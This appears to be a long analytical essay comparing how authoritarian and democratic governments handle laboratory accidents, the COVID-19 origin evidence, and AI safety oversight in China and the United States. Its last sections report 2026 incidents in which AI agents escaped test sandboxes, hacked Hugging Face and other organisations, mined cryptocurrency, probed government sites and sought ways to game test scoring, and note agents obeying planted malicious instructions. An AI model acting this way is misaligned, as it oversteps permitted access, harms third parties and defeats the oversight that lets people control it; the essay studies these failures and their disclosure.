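Two laboratory workers caught SARS in the months before the Beijing outbreak. In Singapore, a student caught it in August 2003 from contaminated samples of a different virus. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* confirms that a military scientist in Taiwan caught it four months later from a contaminated chamber in a level 4 laboratory, the highest level of containment. He stayed at home with a fever for several days before going to hospital. Neither man infected anyone else, but the authorities identified 84 people in Singapore and 74 in Taiwan who might have been exposed.

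Taiwan was a democracy, but Singapore was a hybrid regime, with contested elections that the ruling party never came close to losing. Its government invited foreign experts onto a review panel and published their critical report within about two weeks of announcing the case. A government that does not expect to lose an election can be open about an accident, particularly if it runs a small trading state that depends on foreign confidence.

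In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox, which had already disappeared outside laboratories. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. Parker died, her mother caught the disease but recovered, and the head of the laboratory killed himself. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a duct. It also found that government advisers had let the work continue even though the laboratory did not meet required standards. The government did not officially publish the inquiry's report until July 1980, after a court had acquitted the university of breaking safety law.

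In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle and pigs, broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England. The virus had leaked from old drains at a site that a government institute shared with a private vaccine maker. Both had known the drains needed work but disagreed about who should pay. Inspectors published their findings within five weeks, and a wider review followed in March 2008.

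American laboratories had several failures in 2014. In June the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) discovered that staff had sent live anthrax, which they believed was dead, to laboratories with less protection. About 80 employees may have been exposed, but none fell ill. In July a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom near Washington. The American CDC also admitted that it had contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with the dangerous H5N1 strain and sent it to another laboratory. The staff responsible had known since May but took about six weeks to tell the agency's leaders, so staff in a democratic government's laboratories can also be slow to report accidents.

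The anthrax accident had almost the same cause as the Beijing outbreak. In both cases scientists treated a pathogen to kill it, did not check properly that it was dead, and passed it to colleagues who had less protection. Liang and colleagues had published that lesson eight years earlier. The American army made the same mistake on a larger scale. In May 2015 it learned that its Dugway laboratory had spent about ten years sending nearly 200 laboratories live anthrax that was supposed to be dead. The Beijing outbreak did more harm mainly because SARS spreads between people and anthrax doesn't, which has nothing to do with the form of government.

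### What the counts show about frequency

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infections, found by searching journals, databases and news reports for laboratory accidents. Of these, 238 were in the United States, 11 in China, seven in Turkey, and five each in Germany and South Africa. The search also found 16 cases of a pathogen escaping containment: seven in the United States, two each in Britain and China, and one each in Belgium, India, the Netherlands, Singapore and Taiwan.

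American laboratories have by far the worst record in these figures, but 109 of the American infections came from a single salmonella outbreak that investigators traced to teaching and clinical laboratories in 38 states. Some of those infected had never entered a laboratory but were relatives of students or staff. Most countries would probably have missed such an outbreak, because connecting scattered cases of food poisoning with microbiology classes requires a good surveillance system.

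The count also misses documented accidents. It includes only nine brucellosis infections in Chinese laboratories, so it leaves out at least 19 of the 28 at Harbin. It lists three infections in Canada over 22 years, although Canadian laboratories must report infections. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that caused infections in six years. Blacksell and colleagues date one American escape to 2018, but their source is a newspaper article from 2015. A later review by some of the same researchers, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues), covers only three more years but finds 712 human cases.

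Countries that require reports of minor incidents will look worse still. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must report any release to the government. They made 639 such reports between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, and only 11 involved an infection. If another country had the same accidents but recorded only infections, it would appear to have had 11 incidents instead of 639.

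The ranking also depends on whether we count escapes or infections. The United States had the most escapes, but nearly all the people infected were in China, because of Lanzhou. The infection counts are not fully comparable, since officials in Lanzhou tested 70,000 people for antibodies, and few other accidents have led to testing on that scale.

We can estimate a rough infection rate from the American reports. About 10,600 people had approval to work with these pathogens in 2010, so 11 infections in seven years is about 1.5 a year for every 10,000 workers. To compare regimes, we would need the same figure for China or Russia. Neither appears to have published one, so we can't determine from laboratory data whether accidents are more common under authoritarian governments.

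### What the cases show about disclosure

The records say more about how quickly people learned of the accidents.

| Accident | First illness or alarm | First official account | Fuller official account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1978 | 11 August | Late August | July 1980 |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | 4 April | April, blaming meat | May 1992 |
| Singapore, 2003 | Late August | Early September | Late September |
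| Beijing, 2004 | Early February | 22 April | 1 July |
| Pirbright, 2007 | Early August | 3 August | 7 September |
| Harbin, 2011 | 4 March | September | September |
| American CDC anthrax, 2014 | 13 June | 19 June | 11 July |
| Lanzhou, 2019 | September | 26 December, with too few cases | September 2020 |

The longest delays in disclosure were in authoritarian states, and only the Soviet government gave a false cause. But a full account came sooner after the 2004 Beijing accident than after the Birmingham one, and the British government has been slow to disclose other accidents too. One of its laboratories mistakenly sent out live anthrax in May 2012, and newspapers reported this only in December 2014. American law lets the government withhold the names of laboratories that report releases.

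The facts also came out in different ways. In Lanzhou, officials had known about thousands of positive tests for more than six months but confirmed them only after a magazine published the story. This fits the theory that authoritarian rulers tolerate reporting on local failures. No Soviet newspaper could have published such a story in 1979, and the truth about Sverdlovsk, which the Soviet state had hidden, came out only after that state collapsed.

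The strongest sign that Chinese reports are missing is that all three documented Chinese accidents made people ill. Two infected people with no connection to the laboratory or factory. Most of the American escapes that Blacksell and colleagues list infected nobody, and they are on record because someone reported or investigated them anyway. China has many laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and some must have had similar near misses. Outsiders have seen almost no reports of these, so they can't tell which weaknesses Chinese laboratories have found and repaired.

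## The origin of COVID-19 and what it can show about laboratory safety

Investigators have established that pathogens escaped in Beijing, Lanzhou and Sverdlovsk, but nobody has established how SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, first reached people. The first known patients fell ill in the Chinese city of Wuhan in December 2019. One hypothesis is that people first caught the virus from a wild or farmed animal. The other is that a researcher caught it in a laboratory or while collecting samples from animals. A laboratory accident could have involved an unaltered virus, because laboratories also keep natural ones.

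The Chinese government has withheld much of the evidence that could settle where COVID-19 came from, so the case is mainly a test of how much we can infer from a state's secrecy.

### The Huanan market

Many of the earliest known patients had links to the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold seafood and wild animals. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), written by a group of outside scientists, covers 174 cases that began in December 2019. About 33 percent of the patients with known histories had a link to the Huanan market, 23 percent had a link to another market, and 45 percent had no link to any market. An unexpectedly large share lived close to the Huanan market, even among those with no known link to it. Some of this clustering may come from how cases were found. Doctors at first treated a link to the market as one reason to suspect the disease, and clinics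 nearby may have supplied more of the records.

The authorities closed the market on 1 January 2020. Over the next three months, Chinese scientists took 923 samples from its stalls, drains and equipment, and 73 contained the virus. Some of the positive samples came from stalls that also held genetic traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch and spread the virus. WHO's advisers consider this the most compelling evidence that the virus came from animals. It shows that raccoon dogs were there but not that they were infected, since a sick stallholder could have left the virus. The scientists found no virus in 457 animal samples, but the species they listed did not include raccoon dogs or civets. Traders or officials had probably removed many of the live animals by then.

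Early patients were also infected with one or the other of two slightly different lineages of the virus, and both lineages were found in the market samples. Some geneticists infer that the virus passed from animals to people at least twice, which a market with many infected animals would explain more easily than a laboratory accident would. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a web page arguing for an accident, claims that every case descends from a single introduction.

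The main weakness of the market hypothesis is that nobody has found an infected animal from before the outbreak. When SARS reappeared in southern China at the end of 2003, officials found the virus in 14 of 18 animals at one market, then tested more than 1,000 samples from civet farms in 12 provinces. China has published no comparable results for the farms that supplied the Huanan market.

### The Wuhan Institute of Virology

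The case for a laboratory accident starts with the outbreak's location. The Wuhan Institute of Virology probably keeps one of the world's largest collections of bat samples, according to ODNI (2023), the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies. Its scientists had combined parts of different SARS-like viruses, and some of their techniques could change a virus without leaving a trace. In January 2019 they were experimenting on SARS-like viruses at biosafety level 2, although they had acknowledged since 2017 that such viruses could infect people directly.

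SARS-CoV-2 also has a furin cleavage site, which helps it enter human cells and which its closest known relatives lack. In 2018 the EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that worked with the institute, asked the Pentagon's research agency to fund research that included inserting such sites into bat coronaviruses. The agency refused. WHO's advisers point out that similar sites have evolved naturally in other coronaviruses, so the site doesn't establish whether the virus came from a laboratory.

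The agencies had no sign that, before the outbreak, the institute held a virus that could have started the pandemic, and they had no direct evidence of an accident. The institute did have a bat virus called RaTG13 that is 96.2 percent similar to SARS-CoV-2, but ODNI counts a virus as a plausible direct ancestor only if it is more than 99 percent similar. The genomes are about 30,000 letters long, so RaTG13 differs from SARS-CoV-2 at roughly 1,100 places, while a plausible ancestor would differ at fewer than 300. Several of the institute's researchers fell ill in autumn 2019, but their symptoms could have had many causes, and the agencies treat the illnesses as evidence neither for nor against a laboratory origin.

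Two cables that American diplomats sent in 2018, after visiting the institute, are often quoted as warnings of a leak. In the January cable, which the State Department released in July 2020, the diplomats reported that the institute's new level 4 laboratory had a serious shortage of trained staff. They had learned this from the institute's own scientists, who wanted more American help. They also wrote that SARS-like bat viruses could probably infect people and that it was critical to keep monitoring these viruses.

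The cables contain no report of an accident, an infected worker or a virus resembling SARS-CoV-2. The staff shortage was in the level 4 laboratory, but the experiments that cause the most concern took place at level 2. So although the cables are evidence that the institute was short of trained staff, they provide very little evidence about where the virus came from.

### What governments and WHO have concluded

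In June 2025 WHO's advisory group concluded that the available evidence favours an animal origin, though it could not determine where or when the virus first reached people. It could not assess the possibility of a laboratory accident without records from Wuhan, so it did not rule one out. Twenty-three of the group's 27 original members restated this position in *COVID's origins*, published in *Nature* early in 2026.

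The CIA was undecided until January 2025, when it judged with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. It still considered both plausible (The Washington Times, 2025). The change did not result from new intelligence, and low confidence suggests that the evidence is deficient, inconclusive or contradictory (CP24, *CIA believes COVID-19 likely originated from a lab*, 2025). Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured an animal origin, according to a memo from the same month described in U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article by Hart that argues for a laboratory origin, reports how confident the agencies on the other side were.

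Germany's foreign intelligence service assessed the origin of COVID-19 in 2020, but the public learned of this only in March 2025, when two German newspapers reported that the service had put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80 to 95 percent. The German government has not published the assessment. When WHO asked for information, the government replied that its report was still being prepared.

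China's government published a white paper in April 2025. According to WHO's advisers, it claims that the virus arrived on frozen goods from abroad and treats the search in China for its origin as finished. The advisers found no new evidence in it for the frozen-goods theory and rejected the claim that the search was over.

| Body | Preferred explanation | Stated confidence or probability |
|---|---|---|
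| WHO's advisers, 2025 | Animal | Inconclusive |
| CIA, 2025 | Research-related incident | Low |
| US Department of Energy, 2023 | Research-related incident | Low |
| FBI, since 2021 | Research-related incident | Moderate |
| Four US agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Animal | Low in 2021 |
| German foreign intelligence service, 2020 | Laboratory accident | 80 to 95 percent, according to newspapers |
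| Chinese government, 2025 | Imported frozen goods | None given |

The agencies rely on much of the same information, so it would be a mistake to count their conclusions as independent votes. The Department of Energy, for instance, has no authority to collect its own intelligence on the question and depends on other agencies, according to a 2023 memo that Hart quotes.

How analysts divide up the possibilities can also affect the answer. In May 2020 analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California gave equal weight to three scenarios: an animal origin, the escape of a natural virus and the escape of a modified one. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* reports that they found all the conditions necessary for the third scenario at the institute. If equal weight means equal probability, a laboratory accident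 gets two thirds of the total. But if the analysts had split the animal origin into direct infection from bats and infection through another animal, equal weighting would have given a laboratory accident and an animal origin half each.

American officials have recently claimed more than their own evidence supports. In June 2026 ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) described research at the institute as "now widely viewed as the source" of an unintentional leak. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that had sued to obtain intelligence records, found that the accompanying documents supported much more limited claims. In November the director of the National Institutes of Health asked for an investigation into who had written an influential 2020 paper favouring a natural origin. Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026), an opinion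 column, quotes a co-author denying that anyone besides the listed authors wrote it. Who wrote the paper does not affect the evidence from the market or the institute.

### How much secrecy proves

Secrecy is evidence of an accident only to the extent that the Chinese government was more likely to hide information after an accident than after a market outbreak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of concealment is 95 percent after a laboratory accident and 85 percent after a market outbreak. Someone who started with a 50 percent belief in an accident should now believe in it with a probability of

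(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.53

or about 53 percent. Someone who started at 20 percent should move to about 22 percent.

The same silence from a more open government would be stronger evidence of an accident. If a government hid information after 60 percent of laboratory accidents but only 10 percent of natural outbreaks, concealment would raise a 50 percent belief in an accident to about 86 percent. When a state is habitually secretive, openness is stronger evidence than concealment. With the first set of numbers, the government would be open 5 percent of the time after an accident and 15 percent of the time after a market outbreak, so a decision to open the records would cut a 50 percent belief in an accident to 25 percent, even before anyone had read them.

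The real percentages are unknown, but nothing in China's history suggests they are far apart. The government hid the SARS epidemic of 2003, which had a natural origin, but announced the 2004 laboratory outbreak on about the day doctors recognised it. Officials also had reasons to hide a market outbreak. The trade in wild animals at such markets was illegal, according to WHO's advisers, and the SARS epidemic had shown how dangerous it was.

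Chinese officials may not have known the origin. In 2021 the American agencies judged that these officials had not known about the virus before the outbreak, and that they obstructed investigation partly because they were unsure where it would lead. If they did not know the origin, it could not have influenced their decision to hide information, and their secrecy should not change our beliefs about it. This argument applies best to the first weeks of the outbreak, when police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang. Later refusals may have been better informed, because China's National Security Commission investigated the institute early in 2020 and took blood samples from its researchers. The institute told WHO's visiting experts that its staff had all tested negative for antibodies, but no outsider has been able to check this.

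It also matters which records the government withheld. Suppose it would withhold laboratory records in 95 percent of cases after an accident and 80 percent after a market outbreak. Suppose also that it would withhold market records in 60 percent of cases after an accident and 85 percent after a market outbreak, when they would be more embarrassing. These numbers are invented too. Someone who notices only the missing laboratory records would move from 50 to 54 percent in favour of an accident. Someone who notices that both sets are missing would move down to 46 percent:

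(0.95 × 0.60) / (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.85) ≈ 0.46

The calculation treats the two decisions as independent, which they probably were not. It still shows why a list of missing evidence has to include evidence missing from the market.

China has not tested the farms and published the results, so the lack of an infected animal is weaker evidence against a market origin than it looks. The White House is therefore wrong to argue that evidence of a natural origin would have surfaced by now if it existed. The lack of laboratory records is also weak evidence that no accident happened.

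### Circular reasoning about safety

People often cite the dispute in arguments about whether Chinese laboratories are safe, and these arguments can easily become circular. If someone infers from the staff shortage and the level 2 experiments that the virus probably leaked, then citing the leak as proof that Chinese laboratories are dangerous adds no evidence beyond the shortage and the experiments.

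Some invented numbers show how far this can go. Suppose we are 50 percent sure that the institute's safety was poor, and that the chance of a laboratory origin is 60 percent if it was poor and 30 percent if it was good. The overall chance of a laboratory origin is then 45 percent. If we treat a laboratory origin as a fact, our belief in poor safety rises to 67 percent. If we then use the higher figure to argue again for a laboratory origin, and that origin to argue again for poor safety, our belief rises to 80 percent, and another round raises it to 89 percent, all without new evidence. To avoid this, we have to allow for the 55 percent chance that the virus did not come from the laboratory, in which case our belief in poor safety would be only 36 percent. The weighted average of the 67 and 36 percent figures is the 50 percent we started with (0.45 × 0.67 + 0.55 × 0.36 ≈ 0.5).

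The evidence about the institute's safety does not depend on how the pandemic began. Experiments on SARS-like viruses at biosafety level 2 were a risk even if no one was ever infected. The practice has not entirely ended. In 2025 the institute's scientists reported isolating a newly found bat coronavirus that can enter human cells in a level 2 laboratory with extra precautions, including negative air pressure. WHO's advisers recommended that countries consider putting such viruses in a higher risk group.

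Even a proven accident would be weak evidence of how often Chinese laboratories have accidents, because it would be only one event. It might also reflect badly on American oversight, because the National Institutes of Health helped to pay for the institute's bat coronavirus research through the EcoHealth Alliance. An animal origin would not show that the institute was safe, either.

### What China withheld

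China's obstruction is much better documented than either explanation of the origin. WHO asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about its laboratories' work and safety conditions, but China had supplied none of this by June 2025 (WHO, 2025). When international experts visited in early 2021, the institute's representatives assured them that staff followed proper procedures, but the experts did not inspect the laboratories. China later refused WHO's request for audits and staff interviews, and proposed investigating laboratories in other countries instead.

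The government was no more open about the market. In their 2021 joint report, Chinese and international experts said they had found no verified reports of live mammals on sale there in 2019. Researchers then published a survey that had recorded 38 species of live wild animals, including raccoon dogs and civets, on sale in Wuhan between May 2017 and November 2019. Chinese scientists took samples at the market in early 2020 but did not release the genetic data from them until 2023. WHO's advisers learned of the data only after foreign researchers had analysed them.

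Some Chinese scientists were more open than their government. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, allowed a colleague abroad to publish the first full genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, which let laboratories everywhere start developing tests. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day.

Democracies have also withheld evidence. Health Policy Watch's *Animal source most likely origin of SARS-CoV2 but findings inconclusive* lists, among the obstacles to investigating a leak, that WHO's advisers could not see the intelligence behind the American and German assessments. ODNI (2026) released two memos in June 2026, but seven other American agencies withheld parts of them, mostly citing national security. However, a campaign group had forced the release by suing, and a second release in November revealed more. Nobody in China can use the courts in this way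 to obtain the institute's records.

The two governments also keep different things secret. American files might include what spies have heard about Wuhan, while the Chinese records include the institute's own laboratory notes, staff health files and sample lists, as well as whatever officials learned about the market's suppliers. The Chinese records are the most likely to show whether there was an accident. Without them, an accident remains possible but unproven, and if there was none, the institute cannot convincingly show that.

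## How AI developers in China and the United States have handled safety

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 depends largely on records that the Chinese government has withheld. Companies hold most of the important records on artificial intelligence (AI) in both China and the United States, so the direct evidence mostly concerns companies rather than state-run systems. It covers only a few years and is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

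### Rules written to control content

China has had binding rules for AI since 2022, but its regulators wrote them mainly to control what people read. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how companies first had to register the algorithms that recommend news and videos. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, later adapted this system for public chatbots. In April 2023 it proposed an impossible requirement, that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output. Chinese academics published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final rules that July were milder. Companies can therefore weaken regulation in an authoritarian state too, at least when its leaders want the industry to grow.

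*Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), by the campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC), cites research showing that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. A model can pass a test of these requirements by avoiding forbidden topics, but that doesn't show whether it would help someone make a weapon.

The regulator can still change products quickly. Since 15 July 2026, platforms whose humanlike chatbots have more than 100,000 monthly users have had to submit a security assessment. Before the rule took effect, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew the feature that let users create such chatbots, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven.

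### Loss of control in Chinese policy

Chinese AI policy now covers more than content. In 2024 TC260, a standards committee under the internet regulator, published a national AI safety framework, which it revised in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 version sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The Carnegie Endowment described that version as non-binding but said it might preview technical standards and regulations. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds guidance on agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. It warns that AI's growing ability to improve itself could exceed what humans can foresee and control, but it also calls innovation the first priority.

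China may soon have binding rules for AI agents. In May 2026, three government agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

It is less clear how much weight the government gives these risks. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that the authorities still focused mainly on information security and content. An earlier report by a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI.

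China's counterpart to the government institutes that test AI models in Britain and the United States is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of universities and state-backed research bodies launched in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) concluded in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that its main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not seem designed to test models itself. Some of its members do run tests, for instance of whether a model would advise someone on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. The association's experts appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks, but it imposes no binding requirements on developers.

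American oversight has gaps too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that no single American agency is clearly in charge of testing models or deciding on their release. A June 2026 executive order began to set up a process for evaluating models' hacking abilities, but participation is voluntary for companies.

### What Chinese developers publish

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies from several countries promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise by October 2025, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. Chinese companies also made separate safety commitments at home, which they renewed in July 2025 through the new association. DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known developers, did not join the second round.

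Shanghai AI Lab, which is state-backed, did more than the companies. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a detailed plan for managing frontier risks, along with the results of their own tests, AI Frontiers reports. CAICT, a state research academy, invites companies to have their models assessed and publicises the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. These assessments are voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

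Chinese developers became more cautious in the second half of 2026. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before releasing its GLM-5.3 model in August. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance had created a safety department and described how DeepSeek tries to stop agents from exploiting loopholes in their training goals.

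On 16 October, two ministries then published draft rules that would ban the export of AI that is especially good at writing malicious code, evading security systems, escaping test environments or copying itself, as Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Companies had to register such exports from that day, although the ban was still a draft, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

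By mid-November, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker hacking abilities, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba also withheld its new model's weights, the internal settings that users need to run and alter a model themselves. An official at China's top economic planning agency said in November that new safety standards for developers were coming.

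This is an example of how quickly a central government can change an industry. But the draft covers exports, so it would not by itself restrict the same models inside China. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Ding and Anderson also quote an analyst who thinks Beijing sees these abilities as strategic assets.

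### Tests and ratings by outsiders

Several outside evaluators have found weak safeguards in Chinese models, but some of these evaluators have an interest in the result. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. The department also promotes American technology abroad. Developers in both countries have since replaced the models tested.

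CrowdStrike, which sells protection against hackers, said in October 2026 that attackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Attackers can download DeepSeek's models and run them privately, so the attacks may be better evidence of the risks of publishing weights than of how carefully DeepSeek trained the model.

In August the American security firm Frontier Security announced that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a closed test environment designed by Britain's AI Security Institute. The environment had been set up badly, and the model did not try to break into other companies' websites. Moonshot did not immediately respond to questions, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. Frontier Security gains publicity from such discoveries, but its claim may still be correct.

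American models did worse in a test by the British institute, which relies on developers for early access to their models. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) reports that the institute tested seven models and recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond what the tests allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The institute had turned off some safeguards to find out what the models could do.

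The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine developers. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and a company's score depends partly on whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
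|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C− | D |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D− | D− |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

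The five American companies have an average score of 1.78, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. This counts Google DeepMind as American, although it is based in London. But xAI, an American company, scored below two of the Chinese companies, and Mistral, which is based in a democracy with strict AI laws, came last. If nationality had nothing to do with the ranking, the three Chinese companies would still place this low or lower by chance about 19 percent of the time.

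The Chinese companies do worst on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking. All three received an F, and none has published a full safety framework. They do better on current harms, which depends more on how the models perform in safety tests, and Z.ai and Alibaba are close behind OpenAI and ahead of Meta in that category. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it relies mainly on public information and often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety. Its overall scores may therefore exaggerate how much less safe the Chinese models are. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the worst of that year's American incidents became public.

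### The American incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without naming the source. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so the next day (*OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). By 30 July, it had also disclosed that the agents had accessed four other services (Abdullahi, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026).

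Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and announced on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations, in incidents going back to April. In September it disclosed a fourth case that the review had missed, according to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test.

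| Incident | When it happened | First public account | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 3 to 5 days later | Hugging Face, then OpenAI after 8 to 10 days |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April | Up to about 4 months later | Anthropic |
| Fourth Anthropic case | Before the July review | At least 6 weeks later | Anthropic |
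| Meta's model | Unclear | Early August | The press, with confirmation from Meta |
| OpenAI agents probing American government websites | Summer | Late September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent that contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | About 5 days later | OpenAI |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took longer to discover what its agents had done than to admit it. Anthropic's delays also seem to have come largely from not noticing what had happened. These are failures of monitoring rather than concealment, but outsiders learn about the danger late in either case.

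Irregular, a contractor involved in tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, would not say whether the same fault had affected its other clients, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. After the Hugging Face attack, Congressman Greg Casar called for a law requiring companies to disclose security incidents, according to Pandey (2026), in *Rogue AI Agent Escaped Its Test and Hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI Reveals*.

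Companies may also gain from disclosure. China's state news agency, Xinhua, which has its own reasons to embarrass American companies, quotes a London computer scientist who thinks OpenAI's warning about its model's hacking skills "conveniently serves as an ad for it". But the incidents also set back OpenAI's work considerably, because it later stopped some of its training and shelved a model.

### Pauses, outside reports and the White House accord

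OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After the incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported days later that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

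The companies chose these pauses themselves. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. The American government can also stop a release. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its launch, though it later lifted the restrictions.

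Outside researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety group, published reports on the Hugging Face attack. In its report of 26 August, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI had said in July that its models were looking for secret information to help them cheat in the test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Such detailed work was possible only because OpenAI cooperated, so the reports show what outsiders can find when a company lets them investigate.

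On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

Neither government wanted to slow AI development. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a more measured pace in September, the state newspaper China Daily described this and similar calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Trump also opposed a slowdown. Still, the two governments agreed in September to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*.

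### Why the Chinese list is shorter

A public tracker listed seven incidents each for OpenAI and Anthropic and one for Meta in August, according to StartupCafe's *Un model de inteligență artificială chinezesc a scăpat dintr-un mediu de testare*. Only two comparable Chinese cases have received much attention. One is Kimi K3's escape. In the other, according to *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), developers affiliated with Alibaba found in March that a model had connected to an outside server without permission and tried to mine cryptocurrency.

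An incident appears on such a list only if someone notices it and makes it public. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents. The first notices 80 percent of them and discloses 75 percent of those, so six become public on average. The second notices 30 percent and discloses 20 percent of those, so each incident has only a 6 percent chance of becoming public. There is about a 54 percent chance (0.94¹⁰) that none of the second developer's incidents become public. These numbers are invented, but they show how a developer could have a clean public record without being any safer.

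Chinese developers probably notice fewer incidents. Most known American cases came to light through tests for dangerous abilities, and Chinese companies have published little evidence that they run such tests. Many Chinese models are also free to download, so an agent could misbehave on a customer's computer without the developer knowing.

They may also disclose fewer of the incidents they notice. Since November 2025, companies in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, but the authorities don't have to publish the reports. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, predicts that the government will withhold information after a major AI incident, as it did over COVID-19. No publicly known Chinese AI incident has been serious enough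 to test this prediction.

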